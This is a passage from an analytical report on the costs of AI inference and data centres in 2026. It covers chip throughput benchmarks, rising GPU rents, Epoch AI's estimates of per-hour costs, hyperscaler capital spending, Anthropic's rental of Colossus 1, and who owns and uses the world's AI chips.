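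Measured speeds fall furthest below the theoretical limit when a server is run for speed. GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion weights, has to read about 42 GB for each token at 8 bits per weight. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200s can read 64 TB a second, so a lone user should get about 1,500 tokens a second. The best result with ordinary software at this precision was 136 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortfall to the time a chip loses starting and stopping the thousands of small programs it normally runs in succession for a model, and to other delays. Memory bandwidth has doubled or tripled with each chip generation, but the delay before data arrives has not improved.

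TileRT, a newer serving program, avoids many of these interruptions by running all of token generation as a single continuous program. It reached 494 tokens a second for one user on eight B200s, about a third of the limit. TileRT works with only a few models, and each server can handle only one request at a time.

Sharing chips among users saves little at such speeds. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens and replies of about 1,000, TileRT gave its one user 340 tokens a second and processed 160 tokens a second per chip, counting input and output. A setup with newer GB300 chips, ordinary software and 12 simultaneous requests processed 240 tokens a second per chip, 50% more, but gave each user only 154 a second, less than half TileRT's speed.

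A large host still has an advantage, because it can move chips between fast and ordinary service as demand changes. Xiaomi and Z.ai both sell a fast service that uses TileRT, and according to SemiAnalysis they run it on chips they already had.

### Linked racks and eight-chip servers

Nvidia's 72-chip racks can hold larger batches than an eight-chip server. LMSYS (2025) reports that each GB200 chip in such a rack produced 13,386 output tokens a second running DeepSeek's models, 4.8 times the H100 figure. Part of that gain came from storing and multiplying numbers at lower precision. At the older, higher precision, each chip produced 9,087 tokens a second, about 3.3 times the H100 figure. The GB200 is also a newer generation of chip than the H100, so the test does not isolate the rack's contribution.

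Long prompts cancel much of the gain. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports that the still newer GB300 rack reached at most 226 tokens a second per chip on R1 with prompts of 128,000 tokens and replies of 8,000. That was 1.53 times the GB200's result for the same task.

InferenceX allows a fairer comparison, because it tests racks and eight-chip servers with chips of the same generation. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, at 200 tokens a second per user. A million tokens cost $1.41 on a server with eight B300s and $2.10 on a GB300 rack. In the previous generation, the figures were about $2.14 for the server and $5.92 for the rack. This test may be unfavourable to racks, because high speeds require small batches, which leave much of a rack's capacity for sharing unused. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference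 Costs* tests the same model at 50 tokens a second in simulated long sessions with a coding assistant. The model still cost 54% more to run on a GB300 rack than on B200 servers, but it also cost 47% more on B300 servers than on B200 servers, so the rack was not the main reason for the difference.

These rankings change quickly as engineers improve the software. SemiAnalysis' November 2026 edition, *Agentic inference costs*, reports that the cost of running the Chinese model Qwen3.5 at 100 tokens a second per user had fallen since 18 September by 81% on the GB200 rack and by 38% on the B200 server. The rack cost about five times as much per token as the server in September and about 1.6 times as much by November. After the release of DeepSeek V4, AMD's engineers raised its performance on AMD chips more than a hundredfold in 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day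 43 Performance*. They started from a version that hardly worked, so most of that gain came from fixing problems.

Chipmakers use the same benchmark in their advertising. Nvidia claims that GB300 racks cut the cost per token by up to 35 times compared with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The figure applies to fast service, where older chips do worst. At such speeds, a slightly faster chip may allow a much larger batch, so the ratio depends heavily on the speed a company chooses to advertise.

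MLPerf Inference, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures throughput but not prices. Companies test their own systems under common rules and submit the results. In the April 2026 round, Nvidia reported 2,494,310 tokens a second for DeepSeek-R1 in the "offline" test, where all requests are available from the start, and 1,555,110 in the "server" test, where requests arrive over time and the system has to answer within set limits. Both results came from four linked GB300 racks with 288 chips in total, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*. That is about 8,700 tokens a second per chip in the offline test and 5,400, or 38% less, in the server test.

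MLPerf is less useful for judging whose hardware is best. Nvidia, AMD and Intel submitted different system sizes, models and tests, so their results are only partly comparable, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. Tae Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that AMD submitted nothing for DeepSeek-R1 and Google did not submit its current TPU. InferenceX is more independent because SemiAnalysis sells no chips, but SemiAnalysis works with the chipmakers and software developers whose products it tests.

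None of this evidence suggests that a host needs linked racks to offer low prices. Choi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about expensive networks from their simulations.

### What prices say about costs

R1's output price of $2.19 per million tokens was about seven times DeepSeek's own decode cost and eleven times the cost implied by the SGLang team's throughput. A host that rented H100s for $2 an hour and charged DeepSeek's price would cover the rent of its decode servers at just 9% of that throughput. The gap between price and cost left room for idle machines, staff and profit. Because R1 is an open-weight model, it also left room for other hosts to undercut DeepSeek.

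A host's price is still a poor measure of its cost. If the host covers its expenses, the price is an upper limit on its average cost, but it may sell at a loss to win customers or use a profitable service to pay for a free one. Prices for the same model are also hard to compare across hosts, because one host may store the weights at lower precision, generate text more slowly or accept only short prompts. Discounts for cached input complicate the comparison further, since a customer who repeatedly sends the same long document pays much less per token than one who always sends new text.

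Prices for closed models are even harder to interpret. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* mentions that the firm paid about $5 per million tokens on average for its own AI use in early 2026. Outsiders cannot calculate the margin on closed models without knowing how large the models are and how many users share a batch. The price also has to help pay for training and research, which a company hosting someone else's open-weight model does not have to fund.

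Token prices can fall while chip rents rise. In November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that token prices had dropped by almost 60% since May, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. She also said that rents for the B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch. If rents rose by 20% while token prices fell by 60%, a host would have to get three times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same margin. The recent improvements on InferenceX make that plausible for some models, but hosts may also have accepted lower margins, or customers may have switched to cheaper models. Nvidia has an interest in showing that demand for its chips is strong, and the IT之家 report does not explain how Nvidia measured token prices.

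### Rising rents in 2026

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's survey of more than 100 providers and customers. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as newer chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise first to demand from software agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, image and video generation, and open-weight models. Supply also fell behind as memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised their own prices by even more, and some data-centre operators delayed or cancelled their orders.

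Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the increase in chip rents between January and May at about 30% and identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. It estimates that the two companies used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 and that their share was growing. SemiAnalysis adds that AI developers were renewing contracts even for their older chips, so little capacity returned to the market. The two explanations are compatible, since much of the new demand for agents reaches the rental market through these two companies. Neither analysis separates the effect of higher demand from that of delayed supply.

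Measures of the increase vary widely:

- The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, using figures from Ornn Data, put the rise since January at 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, from late October.
- Baseten, a company that hosts models on rented chips, expected to pay about 94% more for B200s when it renewed its contracts in October, as Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026) reported.
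- Nebius, a neocloud, raised its on-demand price for the H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October and for the B200 from $7.15 to $8.50, according to a customer notice described in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.
- The median advertised price for a group of older chips that includes the H100 and A100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for the newest chips went from $2.12 to $5.45, according to Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The providers and chips behind these medians change from month to month.

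Advertised prices can stay flat during a shortage. A composite H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stayed near $2.80 from October 2025 to March 2026, while the price of one-year contracts rose almost 40%. Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, and by February they had sold out of on-demand H100s at those prices. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market because it sells price data and helps AI companies find chips to rent.

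Higher rents raise the cost of a token in the same proportion for everyone who pays them. At Nebius's new H100 price, DeepSeek's day of service would have cost $195,912, still only 35% of its theoretical revenue. A single user running GLM-5 with TileRT on eight B200s would pay $68 an hour, or about $38 per million output tokens, excluding the separate hardware that processes prompts. Hosts that own their chips or signed long contracts before the increase can keep their costs down for longer than newcomers can.

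A group that wants to run only a few copies of a model may have more trouble finding a machine than paying for it. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left, and some of the largest neoclouds no longer rented out single servers. Eight H100s, enough to run Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits, would cost about $165,000 to rent for a year at the March contract price, or about $315,000 at Nebius's on-demand price since October. Buying the eight chips in early 2025 would have cost $200,000.

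## What company accounts and power data show about building data centres

The rent for an accelerator has to cover not only the chip but also the rest of the server, the network, the building, the electricity and the money tied up in all of them. Epoch AI has modelled these costs for a typical US data centre that a hyperscaler owns and runs, with one gigawatt (GW) of power for computing equipment and Nvidia's GB200 racks throughout. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts these costs at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate the site. Spreading the up-front cost over the life of the equipment, with a return for lenders and shareholders, brings the total to $8.5 billion a year.

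### The cost of an accelerator-hour

Epoch's costs per megawatt can be converted into a cost per chip. Servers make up 60% of the annual total, or $5.1 billion. Epoch counts 24% of the servers' purchase price as a cost each year, so they cost about $21 billion to buy. A GB200 rack with 72 chips cost a hyperscaler about $3.1 million, according to *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025). At that price, the site holds about 6,900 racks, or 490,000 chips, and its total annual cost works out to $1.97 per chip for every hour of the year.

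| Part of the cost | Per chip-hour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Server, including the chip | $1.18 | 60% |
| Network and storage | $0.30 | 15% |
| Building, substations and land | $0.27 | 14% |
| Electricity | $0.14 | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and water | $0.07 | 4% |

The electricity figure is based on Epoch's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71%, and 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads. The network figure uses Patel and Nishball's estimate of $0.8 million per rack for everything outside the servers, and the building figure is the remainder. The total is close to the $1.86 an hour in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* for a hyperscaler that owned GB200s in July 2026. An H100 cost $1.17 an hour.

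The costs of cooling and finance are spread across these rows. Cooling equipment makes up about 4% of the up-front cost, according to estimates from the broker Bernstein in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The equipment adds about 5 cents per chip-hour, and the electricity for cooling adds at most 2 cents.

Returns to lenders and shareholders make up roughly 40 to 60 cents of the $1.97, about three or four times as much as electricity. Epoch's annual charge for servers is 24% of their price. If servers last five years, 20 points of that repay the price and the other 4 are the return. If they last six years, the return is about 7 points. For buildings, which last much longer, the return is about half the annual charge or more.

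### Idle hours and ageing chips

Leaving a chip idle saves its owner only electricity, and the other costs still come to $1.83 an hour. At 80% utilisation, electricity adds an average of 15 cents an hour, and dividing the total by 0.8 gives $2.48 per hour of useful work. At 30%, electricity adds only 6 cents, but the $1.89 total is spread over fewer useful hours, so each one costs $6.29. The true cost at 30% is slightly higher because idle chips still draw some power.

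The site's annual cost also depends on how long the chips stay worth running. Epoch bases its assumed chip lifespan on hyperscalers' depreciation schedules and on estimates for AI hardware. The annual cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the lifespan is three years, and falls to about $7 billion if it is seven.

| Assumed life of the chips | Cost per useful hour at 80% | Cost per useful hour at 30% |
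|---|---|---|
| Three years | $3.78 | $9.76 |
| Epoch's main estimate | $2.48 | $6.29 |
| Seven years | $2.05 | $5.13 |

The rise in H100 rents during 2026 supports a longer estimate of chip life, since customers were paying more for a chip that Nvidia had announced four years earlier. But a shortage caused much of that rise, and old chips could lose value quickly once supply catches up. Faults also leave chips idle. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball reported that the copper connections inside GB200 racks were still unreliable and that operators lacked good tools for finding the faults.

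### Capital spending in 2026

The four largest owners plan to spend about $730 billion, taking the middle of each range.

| Company | Latest quarterly figure | Annual plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $77.3 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $31.1 billion (April to June) | $135–145 billion |

Meta's quarterly figure comes from its own results (Meta, 2026), and its current plan comes from Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026). Meta's spending nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). The quarterly figures for the other three companies come from Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*, and Alphabet's range comes from NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector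 Concerns*. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its plan may not cover the same twelve months as the others.

These sums include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, although Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said most of its $220 billion would go to AI. He also said that inference brings in well over half of AWS's AI revenue. Alphabet spends about 60% of its budget on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). In Epoch's model, servers account for about 56% of the up-front cost.

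Even these companies can no longer pay for everything out of current income. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Meta's operations brought in $31.9 billion in the second quarter, but only $0.8 billion remained after capital spending, and the company raised $24.9 billion in long-term debt. Portfolio reports that Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter for the first time in more than ten years. Meta then offered investors about $35 billion in shares and convertible preferred shares, and plans to sell up to $60 billion more.

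Most of this spending has not yet reduced Meta's profits. The company recorded $6.4 billion of depreciation in the second quarter, about a fifth of what it spent, and the rest will reduce profits in later years. It has also committed to spending about $825 billion in future, up from almost $700 billion in July. Meta will still owe much of that money even if demand for AI is lower than expected.

### What large buyers get more cheaply

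Hyperscalers buy servers in bulk, but the discount is hard to measure. Patel and Nishball put a complete H100 server at about $190,000 for a hyperscaler in August 2025. In early 2025 a small buyer would have paid $200,000 for the eight chips alone. Prices fell between the two dates, which explains some of the difference.

The largest companies can save more by commissioning their own chips, as Google does with its TPUs and Amazon with Trainium, because Nvidia's profit margin is a large part of what other buyers pay. Bernstein estimates that the same capital could fund nearly 19% more racks if the margin on custom chips were around 50%. Only a company that needs huge numbers of chips can justify the cost of designing one.

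Cheap borrowing also helps. A GB200 rack, with its share of networking and storage, costs a hyperscaler about $3.9 million, or $54,000 per chip. Repaying the $54,000 over five years costs $1.47 an hour at 6% interest and $1.72 at 12%. A small company that borrows at the higher rate therefore pays 17% more for its equipment, a disadvantage it can survive. Raising the money at all is harder, because lenders have to believe that customers will still be there in five years.

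This is why smaller hosts want long contracts with well-known customers. Such a contract shows a lender where the repayments will come from and protects the host against the idle hours that more than double its costs. The customer gets capacity that competitors cannot take.

Larger sites may also cost less per megawatt (MW). An earlier version of Epoch's model estimated an annual cost of $10.8 million per MW for a 100 MW site, while a later version estimated $8.5 million per MW for a one-gigawatt site. But Epoch also changed the type of server and updated several prices between versions, so it is unclear how much of the 21% reduction is due to size.

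### Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1

Anthropic planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 they grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, blamed this growth for the company's "difficulties with compute", and customers ran into usage limits, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). In May Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 MW of capacity. The site belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which his rocket company SpaceX had acquired. xAI competes with Anthropic but had moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2.

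Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. SpaceX disclosed these terms in the prospectus for its share offering, and Willison (2026), a software developer, published an extract on his blog. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total as nearly $45 billion. But either company can leave with 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is sure of only three months of capacity and SpaceX of only $3.75 billion.

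SpaceX described its deal with Anthropic as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic intended to use the machines mainly to run Claude for subscribers. Colossus 1 has a mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s. This mix suits inference better than training because a host can run separate copies of a model on different kinds of chip.

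Anthropic's fee covers Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, so the price per unit of computing capacity depends on how much of Colossus 2 is included. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, meaning it has the computing capacity of that many H100s. If the fee covered only Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying $5.71 an hour for each H100-equivalent, well over twice the $2.35 that a one-year H100 contract cost in March. If the fee also covered about 430,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, just under a third of the 1.4 million that xAI plans there, Anthropic would be paying the March price.

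Musk publicly added the condition that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic. SpaceX hardly needs the clause, since it can already end the deal with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic lost Colossus 1, it would lose capacity equal to up to 30% of what Epoch estimates it had at the end of 2025.

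Anthropic has limited that risk by using several hosts. In April 2026 it signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of capacity, and it added CoreWeave as a supplier. Amazon aimed to bring one gigawatt of Trainium chips into service for Anthropic that year. OpenAI has also added Google and Amazon as suppliers. Moving between hosts takes work when their chips differ, and a developer can only move if another host has spare capacity.

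### Power, queues and the choice of site

Anthropic was also paying for speed. A new 300 MW site would cost about $11 billion at Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. That is less than one year of the SpaceX fee, but the site could not have opened within a month.

Data-centre builders will accept expensive electricity at a site that can have it soon, because time matters more to them than the price of power. In Epoch's model, servers and network equipment cost their owner about $530 million a month. If they arrive before the power does, one month of waiting costs almost as much as paying double for electricity for a year.

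A gigawatt of computing equipment needs about 1.14 GW at the meter, and few places have that much power to spare. The builder has to apply to the utility or grid operator and wait, along with other applicants, for a study of whether existing lines and transformers can carry the load. If they cannot, someone has to build new ones. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, proposes that US regulators let grid operators recover their costs only if they shorten these studies. ITIF opposes restrictions that single out data centres and wants faster connections for everyone, including hospitals and housing.

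Existing grid connections are valuable for the same reason. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, notes that some closed industrial sites in Germany and Poland still have connections of around a gigawatt. It also forecasts that builders will favour Nordic hydropower, French nuclear power, and Spanish and Portuguese solar power. Even in its optimistic version, most of the extra capacity that Europe decides on in 2026 would not open until 2030 or 2031. Waits are also long in the United States, where Epoch AI expected the first phase of Hyperion, Meta's large site in Louisiana, to open in January 2028.

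A builder can avoid part of the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, but Epoch AI expects this to raise the cost of the facility. It also requires permits beyond those for land and construction. Permits create public records, which Epoch combines with satellite images to estimate the power, chips and cost of the world's largest AI data centres. A government could do the same for a rival's sites.

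A service that only runs models can be far harder to spot. DeepSeek's whole service used 278 servers at its peak in February 2025. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kW, so the service would have needed about 3 MW, including cooling. That is about 0.3% of the power of a gigawatt site, and many existing data centres could supply it.

### When the machines have to be nearby

Ordinary chat can run at whichever site has power, but uses that cannot tolerate delay, such as live speech, need machines nearby. Data-residency rules, which require organisations to keep certain data within a country, can also make local machines necessary. A foreign data centre can still process the data if the rule requires only a local copy, but the model has to run inside the country if the rule forbids sending the data abroad.

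Running a model on separate machines for one country usually takes only a few racks, since Erdil's efficient setup for DeepSeek-V3 needs 54 chips. But those machines cannot share batches with the rest of the world, so a small country will pay more per token and its machines will be idle for more hours at night.

Hosting a data centre locally does not guarantee local control. A US company can keep every record in Germany by running a data centre in Frankfurt and still switch the service off. Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's AI computing capacity. For this to work, Europeans would have to own the machines, or at least be able to seize them, and have models to run on them.

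### Economies of scale or market power

The efficiency of large data centres may only partly explain why a few companies dominate. The savings from batching stop growing somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred servers, and the saving on construction is at most about a fifth in Epoch's figures. Custom chips offer a real advantage of size, but much of it comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin, which is itself a result of market power.

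SemiAnalysis found, in an analysis from before the 2026 shortage, that hyperscalers had the lowest cost of capital but charged the highest prices. This is hard to reconcile with efficiency as the main cause, because large companies that won customers through lower costs should charge less than small ones. Hyperscalers could charge more because many businesses already kept their data and software with them, which makes switching inconvenient. Some customers may also be willing to pay extra for security and a single bill.

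Nebius' *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* presents a comparison that the company commissioned from SemiAnalysis. It covers the full cost of three kinds of work, including the time customers lose to faults and setup. At equal prices per GPU-hour, AWS cost 9% more than Nebius, and at actual prices up to 113% more. The results deserve some suspicion because Nebius paid for the study and came out cheapest. Still, the 9% gap suggests that a smaller company can run its machines about as well as the largest cloud provider. The 113% gap comes mostly from AWS's higher prices.

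Smaller companies have also entered the market in large numbers. In an older analysis, SemiAnalysis explained this by comparing ordinary servers with GPU servers. An ordinary server cost $220 a month to host and $301 a month in equipment, so companies that were good at running buildings had an advantage. For GPU servers, equipment costs far more than hosting, which leaves capital as "the only real barrier to entry". The only other lasting advantage SemiAnalysis saw among these companies was a close relationship with Nvidia.

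A newcomer can also improve its operations. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave needed about three months to put newly delivered hardware to work in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. CoreWeave's customers include Meta, which owns far more chips than most of its suppliers. Alphabet is also renting capacity from other cloud companies, at a higher cost than its own, because it cannot build fast enough. SpaceX had almost no history as a cloud company, but it became one of Anthropic's main hosts because it had chips and power available when Anthropic needed them.

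The evidence therefore favours access to money, chips and power over technical efficiency. That access is not always market power, meaning the ability to keep rivals out. Lenders trust Amazon because it earns a great deal, and during a shortage anyone who holds chips can charge more. In March, an H100 that costs a hyperscaler $1.17 an hour rented for twice that, and a neocloud with somewhat higher costs could charge the same. Favouritism by suppliers would be a stronger sign of market power. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's shares, which would make them part-owners of a major customer. But chip contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether such customers get better prices or earlier deliveries.

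A host with a few dozen servers can run large models well, so a customer that a large cloud company turns away needs only to find a smaller host with free machines. If only giant sites could run these models well, that customer would have nowhere else to go.

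## Who owns the chips, who uses them and where they stand

OpenAI uses a large data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, but owns neither the chips nor the site. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and the site belongs at least partly to Crusoe and Blue Owl, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. In March 2026 the campus had the computing capacity of about 510,000 H100s. That capacity would be listed under Oracle in a count by owner, OpenAI in a count by user and the United States in a count by location. Control is also divided, since Oracle could stop supplying the machines, OpenAI decides which models they run, and US authorities can enforce their laws at the site.

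### Ownership

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million H100s (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Around three-quarters of Google's capacity comes from its own TPUs, while the other four companies rely mostly on Nvidia's chips (Epoch AI, *Who owns the world’s compute?*).

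Nobody publishes a register of chip owners, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It divides Nvidia's revenue by average prices to estimate the number of chips sold. In most quarters of 2025, Nvidia told investors that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch splits this revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. For 2025, it assigns 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% to Oracle.

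Some of these shares are adjusted guesses. Analysts put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, even though Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch thought this was unlikely, so it raised its estimate of Meta's 2025 share.

A company's share of revenue also understates its share of chips if it gets a discount. Suppose that large buyers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else. Each dollar they spend then buys

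(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With h at about one half and discounts of 5 to 10%, the large buyers get 3 to 6% more chips than their revenue share suggests, and Epoch corrects for this.

Custom chips are easier to assign to an owner. Epoch attributes all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese companies.

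Epoch AI runs its models many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and a range that contains 90% of the results. For Google's TPUs, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch explains that two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly clear which owns more, because some errors affect both estimates. For instance, if Epoch has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, both companies' figures are too high.

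Epoch AI's newsletter put the five companies' share lower, at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. A counting error probably explains the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the data counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents a second time under "Other" owners until 15 April 2026. If the true world total is 20 million, an extra million lowers the five companies' share from 71% to 68%. Epoch AI's other lower figure, around 60%, covers only Nvidia's chips, so it excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

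The remaining 29% is about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had about 850,000 of them, xAI about 550,000, and Chinese companies just under two million, including smuggled chips. That leaves roughly 2.5 million for dozens of smaller neoclouds, national projects and companies such as Tesla. Governments promote the national projects, but companies usually own the machines. Nvidia has invested in neoclouds, partly to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating its market.

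Chip owners outside the five largest together hold more than a thousand times the 2,224 chips that DeepSeek's service used at its peak in February 2025, so the five largest could not prevent a service of that size by refusing to host it. But the shortage of 2026 left few of the smaller owners' chips free for newcomers.

More than one party can have a stake in a data centre. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, for example, though Epoch assigns the whole site to xAI. Companies also use data centres as collateral for loans, which may give lenders a claim on the machines if a borrower fails.

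### Use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing capacity that five leading developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
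| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about the Colossus sites |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that the data centres it used had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Power grew about tenfold over the two years, but computing capacity grew about 17-fold because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, so one megawatt supports about 690 of them. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much arithmetic, so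 one megawatt supports about 1,210 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the power-based estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity against the company's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At the rental prices of the time, that suggests 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, which is close to the power-based estimate. The two methods' estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000.

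In 2025 OpenAI split its capacity roughly evenly between inference and research (including training). Research had taken a larger share in 2024. Inference therefore used about 870,000 of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents to serve about a billion users, or one for every 1,150 people. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. A developer's total capacity is thus a poor guide to how much it needs to serve its customers.

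The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because it uses many custom chips from Amazon and Google. Some independent evidence supports a high figure. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere.

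To estimate Google DeepMind's computing capacity, Epoch starts with Google's 5 million H100-equivalents and assumes 69% of them were in operation. Google's finance chief has said about half of the company's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. That half serves outside customers such as Anthropic and also runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses. Epoch guesses that DeepMind and its models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. This comes to 46% of Google's working chips, but the share could plausibly range from a third to two-thirds.

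Meta's chips are just as hard to divide by purpose. The company uses many of them to select posts and advertisements for its social networks, which earn most of its money. Epoch estimates that about half of Meta's working chips go to its AI lab, but the estimate draws partly on analysts' offhand remarks on a podcast.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic rent

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users of AI chips, yet they owned almost none at the end of 2025. The up-front cost is probably one reason, since the largest companies can finance it more easily. At Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, building the 1.9 GW of capacity OpenAI used would have cost about $72 billion, more than four times what the company spent on cloud computing that year.

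Anthropic has started to buy its own chips, ordering $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply them. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of supplying Anthropic with 1 GW of TPUs in 2026, which Epoch AI takes to mean about 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20% of the year's TPU production. Anthropic will then depend less on rented chips, though it will still need buildings and power.

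Owners also rent from one another. Google, the largest owner, agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI assumes, the price is about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent, nearly twice the March price of a one-year H100 contract. Because SpaceX had rented out part of its capacity, its own AI developer had about 1.1 million of the company's 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026.

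It is also unclear whether capacity counts as the developer's when a cloud company uses it to run the developer's model for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figures probably leave out the machines Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models, which could add as much as 25%. OpenAI does not pay for these machines and, since an agreement in April 2026, receives no share of the revenue from them. Anthropic pays when Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs Claude for cloud customers, so Epoch includes that capacity, roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. In both cases, the developer may be unable to switch the machines to other work.

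### The developers' share of world capacity

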